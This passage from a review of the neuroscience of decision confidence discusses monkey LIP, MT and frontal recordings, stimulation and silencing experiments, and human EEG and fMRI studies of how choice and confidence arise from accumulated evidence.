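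The direction and bet decoders relied on overlapping sets of neurons. Neurons that were more useful for predicting the direction tended to be somewhat more useful for predicting the bet, with a correlation of about 0.2 in each monkey, and there was no sign of two separate groups. At 0% coherence, the direction decoder was also more certain on trials when the bet decoder predicted a high bet. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch found that, during the decision, the direction decoder's certainty best matched the bet decoder's output at the same instant, explaining 13 to 21% of the variation.

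We would expect this agreement if one stream of evidence updated both the choice and the confidence, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks because both decoders used the same spikes. A chance burst from a neuron that counted towards both predictions would shift them at the same time, regardless of what the brain did with it. This problem doesn't affect the finding that both predictions rose above chance at about the same time.

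The more serious difficulty is that the high-bet and low-bet targets kept their positions throughout a session. A neuron with the high-bet target in its field may fire more before a high bet only because the monkey is preparing to look there. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch needed the fixed positions to get consistent behaviour from the monkeys. They argue that a simple movement plan would not show the marks of noisy accumulation, and that even a plan for an eye movement would have to combine two judgements. The left-right part would depend on the direction of the dots, and the up-down part on the quality of the evidence. It wasn't obvious in advance that the brain could work on both at once, because in a similar task requiring simultaneous judgements of colour and motion, subjects could not add up the two kinds of evidence in parallel.

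The recordings show that the bet begins to influence LIP while the monkey is still deciding, but they don't show that LIP computes the confidence. Another area could do that and pass the result to LIP as part of the eye-movement plan. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch published the final version of the study in 2025, where they report the same main findings and call LIP a candidate for the neural basis of this ability.

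### Predicting mistakes without a bet

Recording from monkeys that never bet is one way to avoid confusing confidence with the plan for a bet. Zylberberg and Shadlen reanalyzed Steinemann and colleagues' recordings of 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time, made during a reaction-time task with only a left and a right target. They tested whether the neurons' firing just before the monkey answered could predict whether the answer would be right.

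Zylberberg and Shadlen used only neurons with the left target in their response fields, and counted each neuron's spikes between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. A decoder gave each neuron a weight, added up the weighted counts and converted the sum into a probability that the choice was correct. They trained one version on leftward choices and another on rightward choices, and tested each on trials not used to train it.

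For leftward choices, the area under the curve was 0.72, which means that the decoder would give a random correct leftward choice a higher probability than a random wrong one 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The monkey's eye position before and after the movement gave only 57%, so small differences in how the monkey moved its eyes don't explain the result.

This was unexpected, because motion strength and reaction time best predict whether a monkey is right, and these neurons' average firing reaches a common final level that seems to retain no information about either.

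But an average can stay constant while the firing rates of individual neurons change. Suppose one neuron fires at 60 spikes per second just before a fast choice about strong motion and at 40 before a slow choice about weak motion, and another does the reverse. Their average is 50 in both cases. Subtracting the second neuron's rate from the first's gives +20 before the fast choice and −20 before the slow one, so a later stage of processing could easily distinguish the two cases.

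Zylberberg and Shadlen found this kind of variety in LIP. They sorted the neurons into three groups according to how their final firing depended on the motion, the choice and the reaction time. Neurons in one group fired more before fast choices about strong motion. Neurons in the second fired more the longer the decision took. Neurons in the third reached about the same level every time, as the textbook account suggests.

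The neurons vary along a continuum, so the groups are a convenience, but the differences between neurons are stable. When Zylberberg and Shadlen sorted the neurons separately using odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, 89% ended up in the same group both times. The differences disappeared in simpler tasks, such as remembering a target's location, which is probably why researchers who used those tasks to choose neurons treated the neurons as interchangeable.

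The decoder predicted whether a choice was right just as well from two averages per trial, the firing of the motion-strength group and that of the elapsed-time group, as from all the neurons. High firing in the motion-strength group and low firing in the elapsed-time group meant the choice was probably right. The neurons that always reached the same level were the best group for predicting whether the monkey would choose left or right, but were poor at predicting mistakes.

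The direction and the chance of being right seem to correspond to different patterns of activity in the same population of neurons. Pooling all the neurons predicted the direction about as well as using the best group alone. But the weights that best predicted the direction (area under the curve of 0.96) did little better than chance at predicting accuracy (0.57).

It is less clear why the neurons differ. In about half of the trials, the experimenters added a slight change in motion lasting a tenth of a second. Its effect faded quickly in the motion-strength group, lasted longer in the group that reached a common level, and if anything grew over time in the elapsed-time group. Perhaps LIP neurons add up evidence over different periods, some over only the latest motion and others over all the motion so far. This order is tentative. When Zylberberg and Shadlen resampled the data, the difference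 between the first two groups held up 87% of the time and the difference between the last two 97% of the time.

### How much the prediction resembles confidence

The monkeys didn't report their confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen compared the decoder's output with the confidence of people who had done a similar task, in which they answered by moving a handle to one of four targets. They counted the top 61% of the decoder's predictions as "confident", to match the share of confident answers the people gave, and adjusted nothing else.

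The people's confidence and the decoder's confidence were both higher for correct choices than for errors, and for faster choices than for slower ones. Stronger motion increased confidence in both correct choices and errors, as it had for Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys.

Some of this resemblance comes from the method. The decoder learned to separate correct choices from errors, so any version that worked would be more confident in correct choices. Strong motion and fast decisions usually go with correct choices, so a good decoder will also tend to be more confident when motion is strong or decisions are fast. The comparison still shows that a brain with access to these neurons could produce human-like confidence reports without a separate measure of elapsed time or of the losing accumulator's activity.

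A reanalysis of recordings by Hanks and colleagues tested the decoder further. In some blocks of those recordings, one direction was correct on 80% of trials. When motion is equally strong, a choice of the more common direction is more likely to be right, and people are more confident in it. The decoder likewise gave higher probabilities to choices of that direction at every motion strength, for both correct choices and errors. Because Hanks and colleagues had recorded only one such neuron per session, these predictions were much less precise and could not draw on differences between neurons within a trial.

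In the large recordings, information about direction appeared 0.17 seconds after the motion began and information about accuracy at 0.19 seconds, but the difference was not reliable. This fits Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's finding that the choice and the bet emerge together, and it is easier to interpret because there were no separate targets for high and low bets.

### The losing accumulator

In race models, confidence varies with the level of the losing accumulator and the elapsed time. If each accumulator is simply the group of LIP neurons for one target, then just before the eyes move, the firing of neurons for the rejected target should predict accuracy better than the firing of neurons for the chosen one.

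Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this with neurons whose fields contained the left target. These neurons are on the winning side when the monkey chooses left and on the losing side when it chooses right. Contrary to the hypothesis, the neurons predicted accuracy better when they were on the winning side.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's recordings support the same conclusion, because neurons with a left-hand target in their response fields fired differently before high and low bets on the left. The winning side therefore carried information about the bet. This would be weak evidence on its own, since the two bets required different eye movements and the neurons' firing would have to differ at some point wherever the confidence came from. The race model that fits the same monkeys' behaviour so well, however, takes confidence from the losing accumulator.

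These findings are compatible if we don't equate the accumulators with neurons. An accumulator in a race model is a single number summarising the evidence for one option. The average firing of a group of LIP neurons behaves much like that number, but it leaves out many other patterns of activity in the group. When the model's winning accumulator reaches its bound, its value is fixed and adds no further information about confidence, whereas the neurons on the winning side can still differ from one another in ways that reflect motion strength and time. The race model could therefore be a good description of how confidence varies even if the brain never uses the activity of the neurons on the losing side to judge confidence.

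The probes recorded neurons for the left target only, so Zylberberg and Shadlen were always comparing the winning side on some trials with the losing side on others. They couldn't test Vickers's proposal that confidence depends on the difference between the two sides on the same trial. Neurons on the losing side also fire less, and some may be close to their lowest possible rate, which would leave them less room to signal how far behind they are. A monkey could still use the losing side as a supplement, but the recordings undermine the argument that it must do so because the winning side has no information left.

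### Information the monkey may not use

A decoder can extract information from neurons even if the animal never uses that information. Zylberberg and Shadlen used the correct answers from thousands of trials to find the weights that worked best for their decoder. The recordings don't show that another brain area applies similar weights. These monkeys had never learned to bet, and knowing how likely they were to be right brought them no direct benefit in this task.

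Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge this, but give reasons for thinking that the brain might still use the information. The decoder only adds up weighted spike counts, which is about the simplest operation a later group of neurons could perform. It also draws on activity just before the eye movement, when LIP is sending other areas the information they need to direct the eyes. These reasons make it plausible that a later stage could read the signal, but the brain may not use many of the signals that are easy to decode.

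The monkeys that did bet provide a closer link, because fluctuations in the activity of their LIP neurons predicted their bets even when the dots were identical. But LIP could be receiving those fluctuations from the area that determines the bet, so its activity could predict the bet without influencing it. The signal that Zylberberg and Shadlen decoded could also be an expectation of juice, since the rewards for correct choices were again equal.

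## Stimulating and silencing neurons

Experimenters can test whether neurons contribute to a choice or a bet, rather than just reflect it, by changing the neurons' activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. They can make neurons fire more with a small electric current, or silence them with drugs or light.

### Adding evidence in MT

Neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions, so a weak current can excite mostly neurons that prefer rightward motion, which makes the monkey choose "right" more often. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions* (2003), Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen found that the current also changes how long decisions take. The monkeys chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction faster and the opposite direction more slowly, as expected if the brain accumulates the difference in activity between MT neurons that prefer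 opposite directions.

In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) tested whether the extra spikes also affect confidence. They stimulated 63 sites in MT and the neighbouring area MST, which also responds to motion, while two monkeys did the sure-bet task. They applied the current during the motion in a random half of trials. The current didn't change which answer was correct, so a monkey got no juice if the current led it to choose the wrong one.

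Overall, the monkeys took the sure reward about as often with electrical stimulation as without it, or slightly less often, even though stimulation makes neurons fire in a pattern that no visual stimulus produces and might have made the trials seem strange. But they took it less often when the current favoured the same direction as the dots, and more often when it favoured the opposite direction.

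The current had the same effect as adding 11.2% coherence in the neurons' preferred direction. If the neurons prefer rightward motion, then with the current on, leftward motion of about 11% coherence should look to the monkey like no motion. The monkey should choose right about half the time and opt out more often than at any other motion strength. Dots with no coherent motion should look like 11% rightward motion, so the monkey should usually choose right and opt out less.

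Fetsch and colleagues got the 11.2% figure by fitting the drift-diffusion model to the opt-outs on stimulated trials, after setting its other parameters from trials without the current. The fitted model accurately predicted how often the monkeys chose each direction on the stimulated trials. The size of the effect varied a lot between sites, but the shift in choices and the shift in opt-outs had a correlation of 0.87. That correlation would be surprising if confidence depended on evidence that the current didn't affect.

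With the current on, the monkeys were still more sensitive to the motion when they had turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't offered, so they were still judging how good their evidence was. The current therefore doesn't seem to have simply forced some choices in the preferred direction either.

To test whether the monkeys were already opting out as often as they were willing to, the experimenters raised the current at eight sites to 75 microamps, about ten times the usual level and a level that excites neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkey became less sensitive to the motion, and opt-outs rose from 45% to 49%. In 42 other sessions, the experimenters added motion to the dots instead of using a current, and choices and opt-outs again shifted together.

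The weak current also made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to the motion, yet they opted out slightly less often when the evidence was most ambiguous. Extra noise would explain both effects. For example, if the total averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the monkey opts out whenever the total is within 0.5 of zero, it will opt out 52% of the time. If noise from the current raises the standard deviation to 0.8, the monkey will opt out only 47% of the time, because it mistakes some of the noise for strong evidence.

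The monkeys' confidence therefore followed the activity in MT even when that activity was misleading. If the dots move left at 3% coherence and the current has the effect of adding 11% coherence to the right, the monkey should usually choose right, be fairly confident and get no juice. The monkeys would have earned more juice by ignoring the current, but they never learned to do this. They developed a bias against the stimulated direction on every trial, including those without a current, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart, or at least couldn't use the difference.

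This is good evidence that choice and confidence share a source of evidence, but it doesn't show that they share an accumulator. If separate circuits for choice and confidence both received signals from MT, an extra 11% would shift both by the same amount. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) proposes recording from LIP while stimulating MT, which would show directly whether the current changes the drift of the decision variable there. The result also doesn't show whether the monkey works out a probability or only decision reliability, since both would shift by much the same amount.

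### Suppressing MT

Stimulation shows that extra spikes in MT are enough to change a monkey's bet, but not that the monkey needs MT's normal spikes. To test whether it does, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues suppressed MT neurons with light (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, 2018). They used a virus to make the neurons produce a protein that inhibits them under red light, and delivered the light through a thin optical fibre. They kept the light dim so that it would reach no further than about half a millimetre and affect mostly neurons with similar preferred directions.

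Two monkeys did the sure-bet task in 23 sessions, with the light on in half of the trials. The light reduced activity near the fibre by a third on average, but the amount varied. When activity fell by more than 45%, the monkeys' choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1% coherence, and their opt-outs by 2.9%. Both shifts were in the opposite direction to those from electrical stimulation, though the estimate for opt-outs was quite imprecise.

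The effect on behaviour then faded, although the light was still suppressing the neurons, if anything more strongly than before. Across the ten longest sessions, choices shifted by 3.5% and opt-outs by 3.8% during the first 500 trials, but neither shift was distinguishable from zero later on.

Something similar happened within single trials. Early in the sessions, the light shifted choices by 4.7% and opt-outs by 5.7% on trials where the motion was brief, but had no detectable effect when the motion lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds. This is hard to explain, because even if other neurons take over after 350 milliseconds, the evidence from before then should still be biased. If the light removes the equivalent of 5% coherence for the first half of a 700-millisecond trial, a perfect accumulator should still show a bias of about 2.5% at the end. The brain also can't treat the early part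 of a long trial differently from a short trial, because it can't tell in advance how long the motion will last.

The monkeys probably weren't learning to correct a mistake that lost them reward, since they earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light on. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that areas receiving signals from MT detect that some of the activity is abnormal and rely instead on other neurons in MT or other visual areas. At first this switch would take a few tenths of a second in each trial, but later in the session it would happen from the start of the trial. They call the idea speculative, and the brain would also need some way to compensate for the biased early evidence.

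The effects on choice and confidence mostly faded together, which fits a shared source of evidence. The effect on confidence seemed to disappear sooner and even reverse for a while, but this could have been chance. The team found no such fading when they reanalyzed one monkey's electrical stimulation data, so the brain may be better able to compensate for missing activity than to ignore extra activity. An experimenter who silences neurons and averages over a long session could easily miss the effect and conclude that those neurons don't matter.

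### When only the betting changes

Even if confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice, interfering with a later step should be able to change confidence alone. Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, seem to have done this in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus closely connected to visual cortex. Their monkeys sorted visual stimuli into categories and, in one version of the task, could opt out of the judgement. Most of the pulvinar neurons responded similarly to the different categories but fired less when the monkey was going to opt out. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but sorted the stimuli just as well.

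Kiani and Shadlen's model can produce this pattern with a stricter criterion for betting. In the earlier example with weak motion, the monkey opted out when the total was within 0.5 of zero, which happened on about half of trials. If it instead opts out whenever the total is within 0.8 of zero, it does so on about 71% of trials. The stricter criterion doesn't change the sign of the total, so the monkey is still right 64% of the time when it has to choose.

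Silencing the pulvinar could make a monkey opt out more often by lowering its confidence, by making it demand more confidence before betting, or by making the escape option more attractive. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) describes two monkeys that judged colours and answered with eye movements. After the researchers silenced the dorsal pulvinar on one side of the brain, the monkeys avoided stimuli on the opposite side of space, especially when there was a competing stimulus. They could still tell the colours apart about as well as before, which agrees with Komura and colleagues that the pulvinar isn't needed for the discrimination itself. But the experiment also shows that silencing the pulvinar can change which options a monkey picks without changing what it perceives, so it might make the escape option more attractive.

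The pulvinar results don't conflict with the stimulation experiments in MT, where the current changed the evidence but not the criterion for betting. Fetsch and colleagues checked this by letting the criterion in their model change on stimulated trials, and found that the data didn't justify this change.

### Stimulating LIP

If LIP neurons hold the running total, adding spikes there should change the total without changing the evidence that feeds it. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys during the reaction-time task. They placed one target in the response field of the neurons near the electrode.

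The current made both monkeys choose that target more often, by the equivalent of 2.1% coherence in one and 1.0% in the other. It also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices of the other. It never triggered an eye movement and didn't change reaction times when the monkeys just had to look at a single target, so it probably didn't affect the movement itself.

Compared with stimulating MT, stimulating LIP had a larger effect on reaction times than on choices. Hanks and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to one monkey's data to find out why. The current in MT acted like an extra 9.3% coherence throughout the decision, whereas the current in LIP acted like a single addition to the accumulated evidence, equal to about 17% of the distance to the bound. With no coherent motion and fixed bounds, an addition of that size raises choices of the favoured target from 50% to about 58%.

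This is what we would expect if MT supplies the evidence and LIP holds the total. But the effects were small, and a current in LIP can also excite connected areas, which may have produced some of the effect.

### Silencing LIP

A decade later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* that monkeys could still judge motion well with much of LIP silenced. They first recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys. LIP neurons showed the familiar ramps, and their firing was much more closely related to the monkey's choice than that of MT neurons. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, at the sites where they had found the most typical neurons.

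Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was indistinguishable from no effect, and didn't bias the monkeys towards either target. Nor did the monkeys start relying more on early or late motion, as they might have if the drug had made their accumulation leaky.

The drug was clearly working. Electrodes next to the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and when the monkeys were free to look at either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP isn't necessary for these decisions. The ramps there could be feedback from other areas, or a by-product of long training. They also acknowledge that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can support the decisions without it.

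In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues tested that last possibility. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, always in one hemisphere. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

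All four monkeys initially avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear bias, they at first chose correctly about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80 to 100% of the time when the other target was correct. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

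The neurons stayed silent throughout each session. When the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side at the end, the monkeys still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. The monkeys had recovered only in the task they had been practising, so other parts of the brain seem to have taken over LIP's contribution to it.

### Can compensation explain a null result?

Compensation may be too convenient a reply to Katz and colleagues, since any failure to find an effect could mean that other areas took over before anyone measured it. Katz and colleagues looked for compensation and found no sign of an effect that faded within or across sessions. In six sessions, they also put both targets on the same side, so that the monkey would depend more on the silenced LIP and less on the one in the other hemisphere. The monkey still did about as well as before.

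Jeurissen and colleagues think the earlier injections left too many of the relevant neurons working, which would have produced a smaller bias and allowed faster compensation. They add that Katz and colleagues used patches of drifting stripes instead of dots, which might have reduced the need to accumulate evidence. This second point is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also tried the usual dots and found no disruption. The difference in the amount of silenced tissue is a better explanation, but confirming this would require varying that amount in the same monkeys.

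Researchers can test for compensation if they can identify which area takes over. They could silence LIP, wait for the bias to fade, and then silence the suspected substitute, such as the frontal eye field or the LIP in the other hemisphere. Silencing either of these might cause a bias on its own, so researchers would need to check whether the effect is larger once the monkey has learned to do without the first LIP. They could also record from the suspected area while the bias fades, to see whether its activity becomes more closely linked to the choice. Jeurissen and colleagues do not yet know which area compensates.

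Even the initial bias doesn't show that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing LIP had weak and inconsistent effects on how well the monkeys used the stimulus. It mostly made them avoid one target, much as they would if that target were less likely to be correct or earned a smaller reward. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the LIP in the other hemisphere still had the evidence for both options, so silencing one side may be expected to cause only a bias. But a loss of interest in one side of space would cause a very similar bias.

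The effect may also depend on what appears in the part of space that the silenced neurons represent. Most of these experiments put a target there and the motion elsewhere. In a 2019 study described in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested decisions with either a target or the motion in the affected part of space. Silencing parietal cortex impaired decisions in both cases, but more when the motion was there. This fits with Steinemann and colleagues' finding that some LIP neurons respond to the direction of the dots, and it suggests that Katz and colleagues may have used the arrangement in which LIP matters less.

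Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch count four studies in favour of a causal role for LIP in visual decisions, and one against. The four are not equally relevant to evidence accumulation. Chen and colleagues (2020) found that silencing parietal cortex weakened prefrontal signals about how much an object stands out, and made monkeys' behaviour depend less on objects that stand out. This effect on visual behaviour has little to do with adding up noisy evidence about motion.

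### The missing experiment

None of these five studies measured the monkeys' confidence, and no one seems to have published an experiment that silenced LIP while monkeys were betting. The evidence that LIP contributes to confidence is therefore still correlational, whereas the evidence for MT is causal.

The experiment should be feasible with the sure-bet task. Suppose silencing LIP in one hemisphere biases choices to the left, so the monkey needs 5% rightward motion to choose the two sides equally often. If LIP holds a total of the evidence that the brain also uses for confidence, the monkey should now opt out most often at 5% rightward motion. If confidence comes from a total held elsewhere and LIP only helps select a target, the monkey should still opt out most often near 0%.

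The experimenters would have to put the sure target where silencing LIP doesn't change how attractive it is, perhaps directly above or below the centre of the screen. They would also have to look only at the first hundred or so trials, ideally from a monkey's first session, before the bias fades. That leaves few trials for measuring opt-outs, which may be one reason the experiment is hard to do well.

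## Recordings in frontal cortex and in people

LIP neurons that predict a monkey's bet also predict its choice, so it is hard to say what they contribute to confidence. A neuron that fired differently before different bets on the same choice would be clearer evidence of a separate confidence signal. Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012) looked for such neurons in three areas of frontal cortex in two monkeys (*Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*).

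### Same choice, different bet

In their task, a red target appeared at one of four places, and 17 to 67 milliseconds later masks covered all four. The monkey looked at where it thought the target had been, but got no juice or feedback at that point. It then looked back at the centre, and two bet targets appeared. A high bet earned the most juice if the first choice had been right, but no juice and a five-second time-out if it had been wrong. A low bet earned a small reward either way, according to *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*. The low bet is much like the sure reward in Kiani and Shadlen's task, except that here the experimenter learns the monkey's choice on every trial.

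Both monkeys bet high more often when the masks came later, which they could have done just by noticing that those trials were easier. But at each mask delay, they also bet high more often after correct choices than after wrong ones. On a scale from 0 (random betting) to 1 (bets that perfectly match accuracy), the two monkeys scored 0.57 and 0.45.

The experimenters recorded from 87 neurons in the frontal eye field, 112 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 133 in the supplementary eye field, an area near the top of the frontal lobe that also helps to control eye movements. They compared correct choices followed by a high bet with those followed by a low bet. Between the choice and the appearance of the bet targets, 20 neurons in the supplementary eye field fired differently in the two cases, compared with about six expected by chance. Four neurons in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did, no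 more than expected by chance, and none did in the frontal eye field. The difference in the supplementary eye field was small, with average firing rates of 23.6 spikes per second before high bets and 21.3 before low ones.

This difference appeared about 0.2 seconds after the target, before the monkey had reported its choice. The monkeys did not need to judge their confidence that early, because the bet came later. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch have since found similar timing in LIP, in a task that required both judgements at once.

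Neurons in the frontal eye field fired more in response to the target before correct choices than before wrong ones, so their firing carried information about accuracy. But among correct choices, it didn't predict the bet. This fits the later experiment with unequal rewards, which also found signals of accuracy there but no evidence that the monkeys used them.

A monkey that bets high also expects more juice. Middlebrooks and Sommer think expected reward is unlikely to explain the activity in the supplementary eye field, because neurons there fired differently before correct and wrong high bets, although the reward attached to the bet was the same. However, the monkey was probably more confident, on average, in its correct high bets than in its wrong ones, and if so, it would have expected more juice from them. The test rules out a signal with one level for high bets and another for low bets,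 but not one that varies with how much juice the monkey expects.

As Middlebrooks and Sommer recount, Kepecs and colleagues found in 2008 that activity in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, predicted whether a rat would give up waiting for a reward after a wrong choice. Later researchers silenced the area, which disrupted the link between the rats' waiting time and their confidence but did not make their choices less accurate. Silencing the pulvinar in monkeys had a similar effect. These silencing experiments provide causal evidence, which the supplementary eye field recordings do not.

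### Confidence before the answer

Most recordings from people come from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp and can follow changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, so its source is uncertain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that take several seconds, longer than most of these decisions. Unlike an electrode in LIP, neither method can distinguish neighbouring neurons with opposite preferences.

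The EEG signal that most resembles LIP activity is the centro-parietal positivity (CPP), a positive voltage over the top and back of the head. It rises faster when the evidence is stronger, peaks when the person decides, and doesn't depend on a particular sense or movement. *The EEG signature of sensory evidence accumulation during decision formation closely tracks subjective perceptual experience* links the CPP to what people experience. Unlike the firing of an LIP neuron, the CPP rises whichever option the evidence favours, so it behaves more like the distance of the running total from zero than like the total itself. This makes it a natural place to look for confidence.

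People are usually more confident when they are right, so a link between the CPP and confidence could reflect only accuracy. *Behavioral and neural measures of confidence using a novel auditory pitch identification task* (2024) raises this problem with earlier studies of how fast the CPP rises. Dou and colleagues addressed it using moving dots in *Neural Signatures of Evidence Accumulation Encode Subjective Perceptual Confidence Independent of Performance* (2024), and found that the CPP predicted confidence independently of performance.

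Gherman and Philiastides (2018), in *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, kept the difficulty constant instead. They showed 24 people moving dots, with the coherence set so that each person judged the direction correctly about 75% of the time. On each trial, people reported the direction and then rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Their ratings still varied widely. When the same sequences of dots were repeated in a second block, the ratings were unrelated to those in the first, so the variation came mostly from the people rather than the dots.

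The researchers trained a classifier to find the combination of electrodes that best separated high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. The classifier worked best about 0.71 seconds after the dots appeared, whereas people took 0.99 seconds on average to answer. On trials with medium ratings, which the researchers had left out of training, the signal fell in between, as expected if it is graded. The signal also varied with confidence among correct choices alone and among errors alone. Gherman and Philiastides had found similar timing in 2015, when people judged whether pictures showed faces or cars.

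The 2018 study also used fMRI to scan people during the task and find activity that rose and fell with the EEG signal from trial to trial. This activity appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that also helps to process reward. The confidence ratings alone didn't identify this region, perhaps because they also reflect what happens after the choice. fMRI is too slow to show that the region was active before the answer. The evidence for that timing comes from the EEG signal, so it applies to the region only if both signals reflect the same process. Being right may also feel rewarding, so the result doesn't separate confidence from value.

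### Evidence after the answer

People sometimes realise they have made a mistake just after making it. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, used EEG to study brain activity between an error and its detection. Twenty-eight people saw colour names and pressed a button when the word didn't match the colour of its letters. They had to avoid pressing when it did match, or when the same word appeared twice in a row. If they pressed by mistake, they had to press a second button as soon as they noticed, which they did after 68% of these errors.

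When people noticed an error, the CPP kept rising until they reported it. It rose faster when they noticed sooner, and it reached about the same height just before each report, like a running total reaching a bound. It faded after correct presses and unnoticed errors. People typically reported the error more than half a second after the word vanished, so they weren't taking in new visual evidence.

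The second rise doesn't look like a simple continuation of the first. Before the first response, the CPP rises whichever option the evidence favours, but afterwards it rose only when people were going to report an error. Murphy and colleagues infer that the brain was now accumulating evidence, partly from a signal in medial frontal cortex, that the choice had been wrong. However, the task tested self-control with clearly visible words, and noticing a slip of the finger may differ from feeling unsure about faint motion.

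*Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, a 2021 review, also treats the positive signal after a response as continued accumulation. But Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural correlates of confidence during decision formation in a perceptual judgment task*, found that the choice of baseline can create a link between this signal and confidence. The CPP was larger before confident answers, but the signal after the response was related to confidence only when they measured it relative to its level just before the response. Suppose the voltage before the response is 2 microvolts higher on confident trials, and both kinds of trial then settle at the same level. Subtracting the earlier voltage makes the later one look 2 microvolts lower on confident trials. Murphy and colleagues used a baseline from before the stimulus, so this doesn't explain their result.

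### One accumulator or two

Continued accumulation could happen in the process that made the choice or in a separate one. Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, tried to separate the two processes by showing people more evidence than they needed. Twenty people watched a series of tilted striped patterns, about three a second, and judged which of two overlapping sets of tilts the patterns came from. At first they answered whenever they were ready. The researchers then replayed the same series, but sometimes showed at least four more patterns than the person had ever waited for.

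The extra patterns barely improved accuracy but did affect confidence. In the best model, people stopped accumulating evidence for the choice once they reached a hidden bound, but kept accumulating it for confidence. The EEG data were consistent with this. Signals over motor cortex predicted the answer more than a second before people gave it. Once people had probably decided, activity tracking the evidence for the choice weakened, but activity tracking the evidence for confidence did not.

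The researchers traced the confidence signal to superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortex, but they used a template brain, so the locations are approximate. The two processes are only partly separate because, in the model, both use the same noisy sensory evidence, though the confidence process adds noise of its own.

Balsdon and Philiastides (2024), in *Confidence control for efficient behaviour in dynamic environments*, give confidence a role in making the choice. In their model, a first accumulator adds up the evidence without any bound, and the observer's confidence at each moment comes from this total. A second accumulator, in the motor system, follows the first and triggers the response when it reaches a bound. In simplified form, each step changes the motor total like this:

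new motor total = old motor total + *α* × (evidence total − old motor total).

Higher confidence raises *α*. If the evidence total is 4 and the motor total is 1, an *α* of 0.1 moves the motor total to 1.3, and an *α* of 0.5 moves it to 2.5. A confident observer therefore responds quickly, while an unsure one averages over more of the past, which smooths out noise.

The researchers tested this with 20 people and moving dots whose quality could improve or worsen unpredictably within the first second. People answered quickly and accurately when the early evidence was good and slowed down when it was poor. A model with one accumulator and a fixed bound couldn't reproduce both patterns, but the new model could. It also predicted people's confidence ratings, although the researchers had fitted it only to choices and response times. People decided faster and more accurately when an EEG measure of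 this control by confidence was stronger. A single accumulator could produce the same behaviour if its bound changed with the quality of each stimulus, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that there are two accumulators.

Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*. Fourteen people each judged 2,160 displays of moving dots. The dots stayed on the screen after each choice until the person rated their confidence, with a deadline of either 0.7 or 3 seconds. Even with the 3-second deadline, people gave the rating after 0.38 seconds on average.

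The researchers compared single-process models, in which confidence builds on the evidence total that produced the choice, with models in which it starts afresh. Both kinds fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the researchers tested them against the CPP, which they hadn't used to fit the models. About half a second before the choice, the CPP was already larger on trials where people later reported more confidence. The single-process model reproduced this because its bounds for the choice fall over time, so quick choices rest on more evidence than slow ones, and the difference carries over into confidence. The model that started afresh showed almost no such effect. Neither model explained why the CPP was larger when people had less time to rate their confidence.

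In the peer reviews eLife published with the study, one reviewer objects that this test shows only that confidence depends on the state of the evidence before the choice. A separate process could use that state and then add other cues, such as response time. The same reviewer notes that the researchers compared the models with the CPP largely by eye, and that evidence in the winning model builds up more than twice as fast after the choice as before it. That is odd for a single continuous process, though people may give the later dots more weight.

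These objections are persuasive, and they also reduce the apparent disagreement with Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart. In their account, the confidence process receives the same evidence as the choice from the start, so it should also carry information about confidence before the answer. Grogan and colleagues ruled out a more extreme separation, in which the confidence process has no information about how the choice was made.

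### Electrodes inside the human brain

Doctors temporarily implant electrodes in the brains of some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Recordings from these electrodes are as fast as EEG and much more local, but doctors choose the locations for medical reasons. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings from 21 patients at a hospital in Grenoble.

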